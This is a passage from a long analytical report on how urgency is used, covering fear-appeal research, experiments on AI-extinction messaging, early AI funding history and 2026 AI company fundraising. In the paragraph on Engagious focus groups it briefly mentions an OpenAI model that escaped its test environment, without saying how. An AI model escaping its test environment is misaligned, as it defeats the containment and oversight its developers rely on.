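| Slow-changing, many opportunities | Perhaps worse | −1.78 | 0.078 |
| Slow-changing, hostile | No clear effect | 0.87 | 0.386 |

The study's explanation is that a firm with plenty of money and opportunities can correct a mistake, while in a hostile market one mistake may put a firm out of business. Rivals there also copy any success quickly, so being first brings little advantage. The study covers a single point in time and relies on managers' opinions, so it can't prove that speed caused the difference.

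Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues, in *Fast and high-quality decision-making* (2023), analysed 117 strategic decisions and interviewed six top managers. They found that teams whose members constantly shared information and decided together made faster and better decisions. Teams have to build these habits beforehand, so raising an alarm cannot produce this kind of speed on the day.

*How Decision Makers Think about Time Matters When Unfamiliar Crises Hit*, published in the Journal of Management Studies, used data collected in two periods from 268 American and British entrepreneurs whose ventures were at most ten years old. Those with a natural tendency to act quickly adapted their firms to the COVID-19 pandemic less effectively, while those who paid attention to the present or the future did better. Entrepreneurs who thought mostly about the future adapted best, and those who gave little thought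 to past, present or future adapted worst.

The researchers define the crises they have in mind as surprising, intractable, global, existential and lingering, which is close to how some people imagine the arrival of powerful AI. But they measured impatience as a trait, so their results do not show what happens when someone else hurries a patient person.

### Raising and lowering urgency

Kotter's advice is mostly about raising urgency, but in a crisis that lasts for years, somebody also has to decide when to lower it. The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's central body for monitoring and preventing disease, had to do both during the pandemic. The Journal of Management Studies' *What is the role of timely crisis management?* summarises a study of 45 hours of video from the institute's press conferences, 371 of its daily situation reports and more than 645 outside documents, mostly news coverage.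 It describes three modes in which the institute worked.

In the early mode, the institute recognised the threat and tracked the first infections but did not yet call for drastic action. At press conferences, it stressed calm and a low risk to people in Germany.

In the escalation mode, everyone could follow the course of the pandemic through numbers such as daily case counts and the reproduction rate, the average number of people each infected person infects. Officials used these numbers to explain why people had to act at once and "flatten the curve".

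In the pausing mode, when case numbers were low, the institute held fewer briefings and told the public that the situation was stable. The researchers think this helped keep people cooperating.

The institute also used three forms of urgency. It spoke of a window of opportunity when it wanted the government and the public to act quickly, for example by insisting on vigilance "from now on". It used what the researchers call inceptive urgency when the immediate threat seemed under control but people still had to keep up their efforts. With expired urgency, it pointed to chances that people had already missed, to warn them to respond in time in the future.

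The researchers recommend that managers and officials balance escalation with pauses and regularly replace outdated indicators. That seems sensible, but they studied how one organisation communicated. They did not test whether Germans followed the rules more closely because of it, or whether a steadier tone would have worked as well. The early mode also shows that an agency that tries to match its tone to the evidence may start out too calm.

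### Do frightening messages persuade people?

Psychologists have run experiments on this question since the 1950s, mostly about health. A fear appeal is a message that describes the harm people will suffer unless they do what it recommends. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles containing 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. This is a modest effect, in which a typical person who saw the frightening message would score higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

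The messages worked better when they depicted the danger as severe and told people they were personally at risk. One breast cancer leaflet gave the number of women who develop the disease and then added "You also run that risk!" The messages also worked better when they asked for a single action, such as getting a vaccination, rather than a lasting change, such as regular exercise.

Messages were also more effective if they assured people that they could take the recommended action and that it would help. In a 1966 experiment by Chu, which Tannenbaum and colleagues include, the effect was 0.36 when the message made the remedy sound weak, 0.52 when it sounded moderately good and 1.71 when it sounded very good. Some theorists had predicted that frightening people without offering a remedy would backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that such messages were less effective but did no harm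 on average, and they identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire.

Some psychologists argue that frightening messages make people defensive and work only in very rare cases, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. They have a point about behaviour, which is harder to change than attitudes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles and finds that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one of the articles measured what people did. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and the same share got vaccinated either way.

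### Experiments on AI warnings

Critics often say that warnings of extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

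Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. It rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. In the second, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of hypotheses. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, which was the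 largest. Every group there thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers worry less about other problems. It does not settle whether extinction displaces other subjects in newspapers and parliaments, where space and time are limited.

Longer exposure may change minds more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a talk and discussion on AI and extinction at Harvard. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards, when 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who had known least about the subject changed their views most. But the audience had chosen to come and was already far more worried than most of the public. The survey also had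 no comparison group, and some people may have given the answers they thought were expected.

Experts are harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read articles about AI safety and mostly liked them. Their concern rose slightly, but the increase was too small to rule out chance.

Worry does not always lead to political action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people. Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who want the public to demand regulation. This gives them a reason to find out which messages work, but their test also supports a strategy they favour.

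They explain the result partly by terror management theory, according to which people who are reminded of death defend their existing beliefs and dismiss the message. The evidence from health doesn't fit this well. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions from the theory, using 89 samples in which the message mentioned death, and found support for none of them. A better and simpler explanation is that people respond to dangers they can imagine happening to them. Parents can easily picture a chatbot harming their child. Trippenbach and colleagues make this argument too, and note that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to AI.

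Campaigners may not have to choose between present harms and future catastrophe. In July and August 2026, the messaging firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal Americans reacted to arguments about AI moment by moment. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the story that worked with both sides started with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moved to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, and only then to future catastrophe. Focus groups are small and unrepresentative, so this is only a hint about how to order an argument.

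### Do people get tired of warnings?

Samimian-Darash describes urgency as a demand for constant readiness, and it is unclear how long people can keep that up. In a three-wave survey of 358 employees reported in *Rush or Rest* (2025), those in more urgent organisations put off recovering from work, although this does not establish that the urgency was the cause. Rosabeth Moss Kanter and colleagues, whose model of change is among the seven that Stouten and colleagues reviewed, warned managers that employees may take repeated messages of urgency for false alarms.

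Three old experiments collected by Tannenbaum and colleagues compared people who received a frightening message once with people who received it repeatedly, and in all three the repeated message did worse. In a 1973 study by Kirscht and Haefner, for example, the effect was 0.22 after one exposure, 0.06 after two and −0.10 after three. But these comparisons had only 27 to 60 people each, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

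The AI experiments described above could not detect fatigue, because they did not repeat the warning over time. Polls give only indirect evidence of it. Trippenbach and colleagues note that after three years of prominent warnings, the share of people concerned about losing control of AI had held steady at around 60% and no mass movement had formed. This could mean people were tired of the subject, or that most had never paid it much attention.

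More recent polling shows little sign of boredom. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely US voters by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation. In the survey, 56% were more concerned than excited about the growth of AI, and 74% expected it to become a more important political issue. But someone can expect an issue to matter more and still be sick of hearing about it, so a proper test would have to follow the same people for months.

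### From firms and health agencies to AI

The advice to diagnose a problem before raising the alarm applies easily to AI. Employees want to know what is wrong and why a particular change would fix it, and legislators have the same reasons to ask. Offering a remedy also matters for AI, but it is harder to do. A health agency that warns people about tetanus can tell them where to get vaccinated, but someone who fears that AI will cause human extinction can't protect herself alone, and one vote or letter rarely decides anything.

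Campaigners can still make the next step concrete, for example by asking people to write to their representative about a particular bill. This is also a single action, the kind that fear appeals prompt best. But people often disagree about whether the bill would help, and a confident promise that it will work may make the appeal more persuasive but no more accurate.

Kotter's target of 75% makes sense where a chief executive can reorganise the company once managers agree, but his model can be wrong even for a large public body. The U.S. Army War College teaches future senior leaders from Kotter's book, yet according to an account of its course, his steps are hard to apply in the military bureaucracy and can be counterproductive. Leaders without ready access to the very top lack the control the model assumes. People who warn about AI usually have even less control, and they need separate companies,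 legislatures and rival countries to act.

The Robert Koch Institute could point to case numbers both when it raised the urgency and when it lowered it. AI has plenty of numbers, such as test scores and computing power in use, but people disagree about how much danger they imply. Lowering the urgency can also make an honest forecaster look as if their prediction has failed. When Kokotajlo moved his median date back, newspapers reported a bigger delay than there had been.

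The research on firms suggests asking whether anyone could correct a hasty decision later. A legislature can amend a badly written reporting rule the following year, so passing it quickly carries little risk. A company that publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download can't take it back. The harm from delay can be just as hard to reverse if the danger arrives first. The studies of firms do not help much with that problem, because a market opportunity that one firm misses is rarely the last one for everybody.

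People who hear that a disease is spreading have no reason to spread it faster. But critics of AI warnings point out that a company or government that hears powerful AI is near may decide to build it first. Experiments that measure only whether the audience follows the advice would miss this effect.

A warning's effect on people also does not show whether it is true. In a 1974 experiment that Tannenbaum and colleagues include, Smart and Fejer gave people frightening messages about drugs. Messages about marijuana had no clear effect on what people intended to do, among users or non-users. A message about a drug that did not exist had an effect of 1.66, more than five times the average for fear appeals. People probably knew enough about marijuana to doubt what they read, but knew nothing about the fictitious drug that would help them judge the warning. Most people similarly know too little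 to judge claims that superintelligence is or is not coming.

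## How did early AI researchers use promises and threats to win funding?

Few of the officials who funded early AI research could tell whether a thinking machine was ten years away or a hundred, so they had to decide how far to trust the people asking for money. Until the early 1970s, researchers mostly promised what their machines would soon do. In the 1980s, some warned instead that Japan would build thinking machines first.

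### Promises from 1955 to 1970

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer of work on "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College. They wrote that a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" in one summer. They started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the foundation's officers were sceptical but gave $7,500.

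Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to Dartmouth in 1956 with a working program, the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems from a famous treatise on mathematical logic. In 1957 Simon told a meeting of operations researchers, who use mathematics to help organisations make decisions, that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music.

*Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) recounts that the mathematician Richard Bellman called such statements "magnificent" but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell replied that they were being responsible, because they wanted leaders to pay attention to developments that were probably a decade away. This was a claim of urgency as well as a forecast. Their chess prediction came true about thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

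In 1960 Simon went further, writing that within "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically capable of replacing people in every function in an organisation. He was an expert on organisations, and he was forecasting what machines would be able to do, not how quickly firms would buy them. By 1985 machines still could not do this.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" in a 1965 paper as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of the cleverest person. He thought people would more likely than not build one before the end of the twentieth century. Such a machine could design better machines, so Good expected an "intelligence explosion", an early version of the idea of recursive self-improvement. He also claimed that human survival depended on building the machine early.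 In 1998 he wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" should be replaced with "extinction".

The best-known prediction of the period may be a misquotation. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that in "three to eight years" a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being. Minsky denied having said it. But he had written in a 1967 book that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation, so the magazine probably misstated his timeline but not his optimism.

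Predictions like these also alarmed people. The US Department of Labor counted more than 800 publications on automation and its effects between 1956 and 1963. Garvey thinks AI researchers' claims contributed directly to the fear of mass unemployment, which faded in the late 1960s when the predicted machines did not appear.

### Who paid, and why

Garvey also argues that Simon and Newell's predictions persuaded the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to fund AI on a large scale. The government had created ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite.

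The dates do not fit very well with the idea that promises and threats won early AI researchers their funding. In the late 1950s the Air Force and the Navy paid for most of Simon and Newell's work, and the sums were modest. The AI project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began in 1957 with a room, two programmers, a secretary and a machine for punching cards. Large sums arrived only after 1962, when ARPA opened a computing office under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. One project he funded at MIT received $2.3 million a year, about a third of which went to AI.

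Licklider wanted people and computers to work closely together, and he thought AI would help military commanders. He was much less sure of dates than Simon. In a 1960 paper he guessed that people and machines would do their best thinking together for about fifteen years before machines could manage alone, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

Newell later wrote that support on ARPA's scale "had not been in our wildest imaginings", which suggests he did not think his predictions had won it. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the agency's later AI programme, quotes his recollection that researchers told ARPA what they would do only "in sort of general terms". Licklider had taught at MIT, and he funded people he knew and trusted. Bold predictions probably helped make AI prestigious, but personal connections seem to have mattered more in deciding who got the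 money.

### The cuts of the 1970s

The politics of the Vietnam War ended this kind of trust. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding basic research without a direct military use. Congress dropped the rule a year later, but the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply. In 1972 ARPA added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA.

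George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, demanded that researchers state their goals and set milestones. He said the researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". Before he arrived, DARPA's computing office spent about 60% of its budget on basic research and 40% on applied research. By the time he left, the proportions had roughly reversed.

A speech recognition programme shows how hard it was to tell whether researchers had kept a promise. From 1971 DARPA spent $3 million a year on systems meant to understand about 1,000 spoken words. After five years, a system from Carnegie Mellon University called HARPY came closest to the goals and may have beaten them. But nobody had fully settled in advance how to test the systems, so DARPA's managers and the researchers disagreed about whether the programme had succeeded. DARPA ended the programme without paying for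 the five-year continuation the programme's founder had planned.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field, and he reported in 1973. He approved of practical work on automation and of computer studies of the brain, but not of the attempt to unite them in a general science of machine intelligence. He complained that no part of the field had "produced the major impact that was then promised". In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, Haigh (2023) says the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh. If so, officials may have used the broken promises as grounds for a decision they already wanted to make.

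Many accounts call 1974 to 1980 the first "AI winter", a period when funding and confidence collapsed. Garvey agrees and blames researchers' promises. His best evidence is the roboticist Hans Moravec's recollection that researchers had promised ARPA too much, delivered much less, and then felt unable to promise less in their next proposal, "so they promised more".

Haigh, a historian of computing, disagrees that there was a general AI winter. The main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, while its parent body, the Association for Computing Machinery, grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Haigh suggests that the cuts hurt a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote the memoirs.

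Both accounts can be right, because membership measures interest, not funding. The effect of broken promises is also hard to separate from that of the Vietnam War. DARPA's total budget, adjusted for inflation, fell steadily between 1970 and 1976, so AI was not the only field to suffer. Disappointment with AI probably made it easier to cut when officials were cutting many programs.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

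In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that could reason with knowledge. Garvey puts its budget at $500 million. The plan was to run many processors at once and to program them in the language of formal logic.

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a former student of Simon's, had advised the Japanese planners. He was a leader in expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules, such as rules for working out a molecule's structure. In an invited speech at the Tokyo conference where Japan announced the project, he praised it and called for more international collaboration. He then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it.

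In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that knowledge was becoming the main source of national wealth and that Japan, which had few natural resources, meant to dominate the industry that produced it. If the United States did nothing, it might become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They called for a large national project and said it was essential to defence.

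Garvey sees this as a plan to revive AI funding with a threat after promises had stopped working. The contrast between Feigenbaum's speech in Tokyo and his warnings at home supports this view, but it does not prove that Feigenbaum was insincere, since admiring a rival's project is a good reason to worry about it.

McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory in the 1960s, objected in his 1983 review of *The Fifth Generation* to "apocalyptic language" implying that only one country's computer industry could survive. He had visited the Japanese project and found about forty engineers and scientists, all under 35 and on loan from computer companies for three years. He asked who was working on common sense, his own subject, and learned that nobody was.

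McCarthy expected the Japanese to succeed in building the parallel machines, which he considered straightforward engineering. He doubted they would reach their more ambitious goals in ten years, because those required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. For the same reason, he opposed an American project modeled on the Moon landings, whose planners could foresee the work through to the end. He preferred to fund the best ideas that researchers proposed themselves, which would also have benefited him. He wrote in a note below his draft that journalists like to hold readers' attention by threatening them with death.

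### How DARPA sold Strategic Computing

DARPA responded with Strategic Computing, a programme that spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Roland and Shiman interviewed the people who ran it and read many of their papers, so they could compare the founders' own reasons for the programme with the arguments the founders used to win funding.

Robert Kahn, who had helped invent the internet's basic protocols, took over DARPA's computing office in 1979. He made a larger budget a condition of accepting the job. He believed that computers would transform society and that advances in chips, parallel computers and AI were ready for use. Japan's announcement in 1981 gave him another reason to ask for more money.

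In his first full proposal, in September 1982, Kahn cited competition with Japan to justify the size of the budget, between $648 million and $730 million over six years. When he rewrote it in May 1983, he made the Soviet Union the main rival. DARPA published the plan that October as *Strategic Computing* (1983), and its executive summary does not mention Japan. The plan made a military case, and one of its examples was a radar that lost track of four aircraft when they suddenly flew off in different directions, because its programmers had not foreseen the tactic.

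Japan was much more prominent in private appeals. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, later told Roland and Shiman that "we trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies", that he had used the argument "unabashedly" with members of Congress, and that he had travelled to Japan to gather material for it. Yet he and Kahn thought the Japanese were far behind the United States and had chosen the wrong technical approach.

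Cooper gave this account after the Japanese project had disappointed people, so he may have exaggerated how skeptical he was at the time. Others were alarmed. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, said that when he learned of the Japanese plan he "got on the horn and started screaming". In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat and urged the agency to spend substantially more than the $50 million it had requested for the first year.

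Japan was one of several reasons for the programme, but a much larger part of the case to Congress. DARPA first offered computer researchers money for equipment and basic technology, while it offered the armed forces new weapons and battle planning. Roland and Shiman conclude that Kahn and Cooper believed least in the argument that did most to win over Congress.

Garvey quotes Feigenbaum as saying that his book "definitely helped sell that project". That is plausible, but the book did not start the project, since Kahn had written his proposal the year before. Garvey also presents a new research consortium of American computer companies as a response to the book, but the industry leaders who founded it first met early in 1982. The Japanese announcement had already prompted both plans.

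### What the money bought

President Reagan signed the law that funded Strategic Computing in December 1983. DARPA planned to spend about $600 million over five years, with $50 million in the first, $95 million in the second and $150 million in the third.

Kahn did not want to promise particular results by particular dates, for much the same reason as McCarthy. Kahn liked to say that asking for such promises was like asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they were going to find. Cooper insisted on milestones because he thought Congress would not pay without them. The table compares some of the goals in the 1983 plans with the results that Roland and Shiman report.

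| Part of the programme | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicle | Cross 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h, scout a target and report back | Cancelled |
| Pilot's assistant | Help a pilot with navigation, tactics and strategy | Some useful parts, then cancelled |
| Naval battle management | Plan operations with an expert system of about 20,000 rules | Two expert systems that the navy used |
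| Speech recognition | Understand 10,000 words in an office and 500 in a noisy place such as a cockpit | Goals met or exceeded |
| Parallel computers | Process signals at a trillion operations a second by 1990 | Working machines that were hard to program; the speed came later |

Expert systems were the biggest disappointment, because every military application depended on them. The driverless vehicle needed about 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second, but existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. According to *ARPA and SCI*, an essay on Roland and Shiman's book, the hardware did become fast enough. But nobody found a practical way to write down so much human knowledge, or to keep a very large set of rules working together.

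Some experts had doubted the plan early on. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's most important computers in the 1960s, sat on a panel that reviewed it for the Defense Department. He feared that it would waste a generation of young scientists on problems that were not ready to be solved. The panel's report in December 1984 included his dissent, but by then the plan was already receiving money.

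Strategic Computing ended quietly in June 1993 without producing the promised machine intelligence. DARPA had moved the remaining effort into high-performance computing.

### Broken promises and empty threats?

Garvey argues that AI researchers rarely kept their promises, but that those promises were "absolutely essential" to their funding, and that when promises lost their value, researchers turned to threats. By the mid-1990s, in his view, AI was little more than "a morass of broken promises and empty threats".

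Simon's dates were badly wrong, and Strategic Computing missed its central goal. The Japanese threat was also largely empty. Garvey points out that the Fifth Generation project was basic research and included no plans for commercial products. Japan did not come to dominate computing, and its economy slumped in the early 1990s.

The Japanese threat came to nothing, but apparently not because of America's response. Roland and Shiman find that the American lead in AI grew during the programme, but even some of the programme's supporters thought the Japanese had already taken a wrong turn when the United States responded.

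Garvey is less convincing when he treats a threat as equivalent to a promise because both commit the speaker to future action. Feigenbaum was warning about what Japan would do and committed himself to nothing, so the warning was harder to hold against him. If Japan failed, he could say that America had responded in time. Simon had no such excuse when a human was still world chess champion in 1967.

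The research was more productive than "morass" suggests. The speech programme that DARPA ended in the 1970s trained James and Janet Baker, who founded Dragon Systems in 1982. DARPA supported the company under new contracts from 1986, and in 1997 Dragon launched software that let people dictate to a personal computer without pausing between words. IBM released a similar product within weeks, and the two companies had sold more than 75,000 copies by the end of the year. LISP, the programming language McCarthy developed for AI in the late 1950s, influenced many later languages, including Java.

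Strategic Computing also paid for much of the early work on parallel computers and for self-driving research vehicles at Carnegie Mellon, which drove slowly and badly. *ARPA and SCI* connects those vehicles to the driverless car races that DARPA held in the 2000s, and those races to Waymo's robotaxis.

The largest claim of success is for DART, a program that planned the movement of troops and supplies for the 1991 Gulf War. Victor Reis, a former director of DARPA, said it repaid the agency's thirty years of spending on AI within a few months. Reis had an obvious interest in saying so, and the essay notes that his claim may mainly show how expensive wars are, how inefficient military planning was, or how little DARPA had spent on AI.

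The original forecasts were wrong despite these results. An official who paid for a driverless scout vehicle to be ready by the early 1990s did not get one, and the taxis came too late to help. But a funder who had rejected every proposal with an implausible deadline would also have turned down the research behind dictation software and driverless cars.

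## How are short timelines used to raise money today?

The largest appeals for AI money now go to investors. DARPA spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing in ten years, while Anthropic alone had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to Engadget's *Anthropic files to go public* (2026). In November it raised tens of billions more by selling shares to the public. AI safety charities ask for far less, but they often give donors the same reason to hurry.

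### Why a near date is worth money

Investors value money less the longer they must wait for it. An investor who wants a return of 20% a year would pay about $579 million today for a guaranteed $1 billion in three years, but only $65 million for the same sum in fifteen. A company that moves investors' expectations from fifteen years to three can therefore multiply its value by about nine without promising a bigger payoff. Many venture capital funds also have to return money to their backers after about ten years, so a payoff in fifteen years is of little use to them.

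Short timelines matter even more to investors if the first company to reach advanced AI keeps its lead. That company could use AI to speed up its research and improve its models faster than anyone else, in which case investment would be most valuable before the race was decided. If rivals could always catch up, investors could wait to see which company had the best product.

Waiting to invest can also be expensive. Investors valued Anthropic at about $380 billion early in 2026, at $965 billion in May and, counting employees' options and restricted shares, at about $1.5 trillion when it went public in November. Much of that rise came from the company's very fast sales growth. A rising price is a reason to buy only if it will keep rising. If most investors already expect AGI by 2028, today's price includes that expectation, and a buyer who shares it would not profit from being right.

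A forecast is most useful for raising money when it is close enough to excite investors but leaves enough time for their money to matter. Data centres take time to build, so a company that expected the AI race to end in six months would have little use for new capital.

### Anthropic's 2023 pitch

In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch reported on documents that Anthropic had prepared for investors. The company wanted $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion. AIwire (2023) quoted passages in which Anthropic said that its future models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". Anthropic also said it believed that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

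The second statement gave investors a deadline. A company needs chips and researchers before it can train a model, so anyone who wanted to own part of a winning company in 2025 had to invest well before then. Anthropic later raised $450 million in that round, 50% more than the amount in the documents.

At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind. Whether the forecast has held up depends on what Anthropic meant.

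| Possible meaning | Evidence by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers will not catch the leading group | No newcomer has, but Chinese developers are only months behind | Right so far, by a small margin |
| Members of the leading group will not overtake each other | The lead changed hands during 2026 | Wrong |
| The group's lead will grow after 2026 | The next "cycles" have barely begun | Too early to say |
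| AI will begin to automate large parts of the economy | AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies, but most other work has changed less | Partly right |

Commentary from 2026 describes the lead in AI changing more than once. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described OpenAI as "playing catch-up despite its early lead". In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic in front but warned that its lead "could be fleeting". By autumn the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic had released several unpopular models while OpenAI's Astra impressed people, and had then retaken the lead with Opus 5.5.

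Anthropic could answer that it wrote "companies", in the plural, and that a group can be impossible to catch even if its members swap places. That is a fair reading, but it makes the pitch less exciting, because an investor who buys into one of three companies that keep overtaking each other has no guarantee of owning the eventual winner.

The word "far" causes more trouble, because Anthropic gave no unit for it. If progress doubles in pace, a rival that stays six months behind by the calendar is missing as much improvement as a year used to bring. Someone could describe that gap as stable or as widening. Anthropic also didn't say how long a cycle lasts, so its supporters could postpone the test for years.

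Funding also makes the forecast harder to score. If no newcomer catches up in 2027, it may be because nobody else could afford the chips. The forecast would then be partly self-fulfilling, because investors who believed it paid for the leaders' chips.

The people who invested in 2023 didn't need the forecast to be right to make money. The company's valuation rose more than 360-fold between the 2023 documents and the public share sale. Their return was smaller because the company issued many new shares along the way, but it was still very large.

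### OpenAI's memo on computing capacity

In April 2026, OpenAI sent investors a memo saying that its lead over Anthropic was growing. The subject line was "Compute is the ballgame", according to the newsletter writer taekim in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) noted that the memo followed Anthropic's announcement of a more powerful model, Mythos, and came while Anthropic was considering a share sale.

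OpenAI measured the race in gigawatts of electrical power that a company's computers can draw. It put its own capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, and planned for 30 by 2030. It estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and expected it to reach 7 or 8 by the end of 2027. Even against the top of that range, OpenAI wrote, "our ramp is materially ahead and widening".

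According to Quartz's (2026) summary, the memo argued that the lead would last because better chips and models make AI cheaper to run, the savings pay for better products, and those products bring in customers and revenue. If this is right, even a small lead today is very valuable, and an investor should back the leader at once. The argument does not depend on a date for AGI. It is much the same as Anthropic's 2023 argument, except that a different company is in the lead.

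OpenAI's own figures support "widening" in absolute terms, but not clearly in relative terms. OpenAI expected to reach the "low-double-digit range" within a year. If that means 10 gigawatts, and Anthropic reaches 8 by the end of 2027, the gap grows from 0.5 gigawatts to 2, but the ratio of OpenAI's capacity to Anthropic's falls from 1.36 to 1.25. The ratio could rise instead if OpenAI is well beyond 10 gigawatts by then. The figures for Anthropic were also a competitor's estimates.

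OpenAI had said that Anthropic's caution about buying computers looked like "underestimating how fast demand would arrive", and later events gave this criticism some support. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company attributing the change mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts.

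A shortage of chips cost Anthropic a lot of money but did not stop it from competing. Between May and October, it agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from SpaceXAI and expected to have all of it by December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

### A model too dangerous to release

Anthropic said in April 2026 that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release because hackers could use it to break into important computer systems. It let about 40 organisations use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic was reportedly preparing to go public at the time. In *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, Nolan (2026) asked what the decision to limit the model's release meant for investors.

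When a company warns that its model is dangerously good at hacking, it also tells investors that the model is very capable. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of AI at Syracuse University, told Nolan that working closely with a small group of companies would appeal to security chiefs, who are potential customers. Richard Whaling of the start-up Charlemagne Labs shared Anthropic's concerns about misuse but suspected the company also lacked the computers to offer such a large model to everyone. These explanations could all be true.

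Holding a model back can also make investors hurry to buy in before the revenue appears, because they know that the product exists and that wider sales will probably follow. When Anthropic raised $65 billion at the end of May, it also promised to release the model widely within weeks (Fortune, 2026).

Nobody can say how much of the valuation came from Mythos. Nolan reports that Anthropic's annual revenue rate had reached $30 billion, after sales rose an implied 58% in March alone. Those figures would have attracted investors even if Anthropic had issued no warning. Anthropic also gave up sales by limiting access and covered the first $100 million of the participants' costs, which is more than it would have needed to spend if it wanted only publicity.

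### What a company says when investors can sue

Executives can speculate freely in an essay or an interview, but a company has to be more careful when it sells shares to the American public. It must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the statement contains an important falsehood or omits an important fact, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares may also have to pay. A 1995 law protects many corporate forecasts from such lawsuits, but it does not cover a company's first public sale of shares.

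Anthropic announced its confidential draft on 1 June 2026. The two-paragraph notice included no price, number of shares or discussion of the future of AI. Three days later, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic published a blog post warning that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement. They wrote that Claude already produced more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public.

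The public filing followed on 26 October. Its language differs from that of Anthropic's other statements in ways that suggest the work of lawyers.

| Subject | Outside the filing | In the filing |
|---|---|---|
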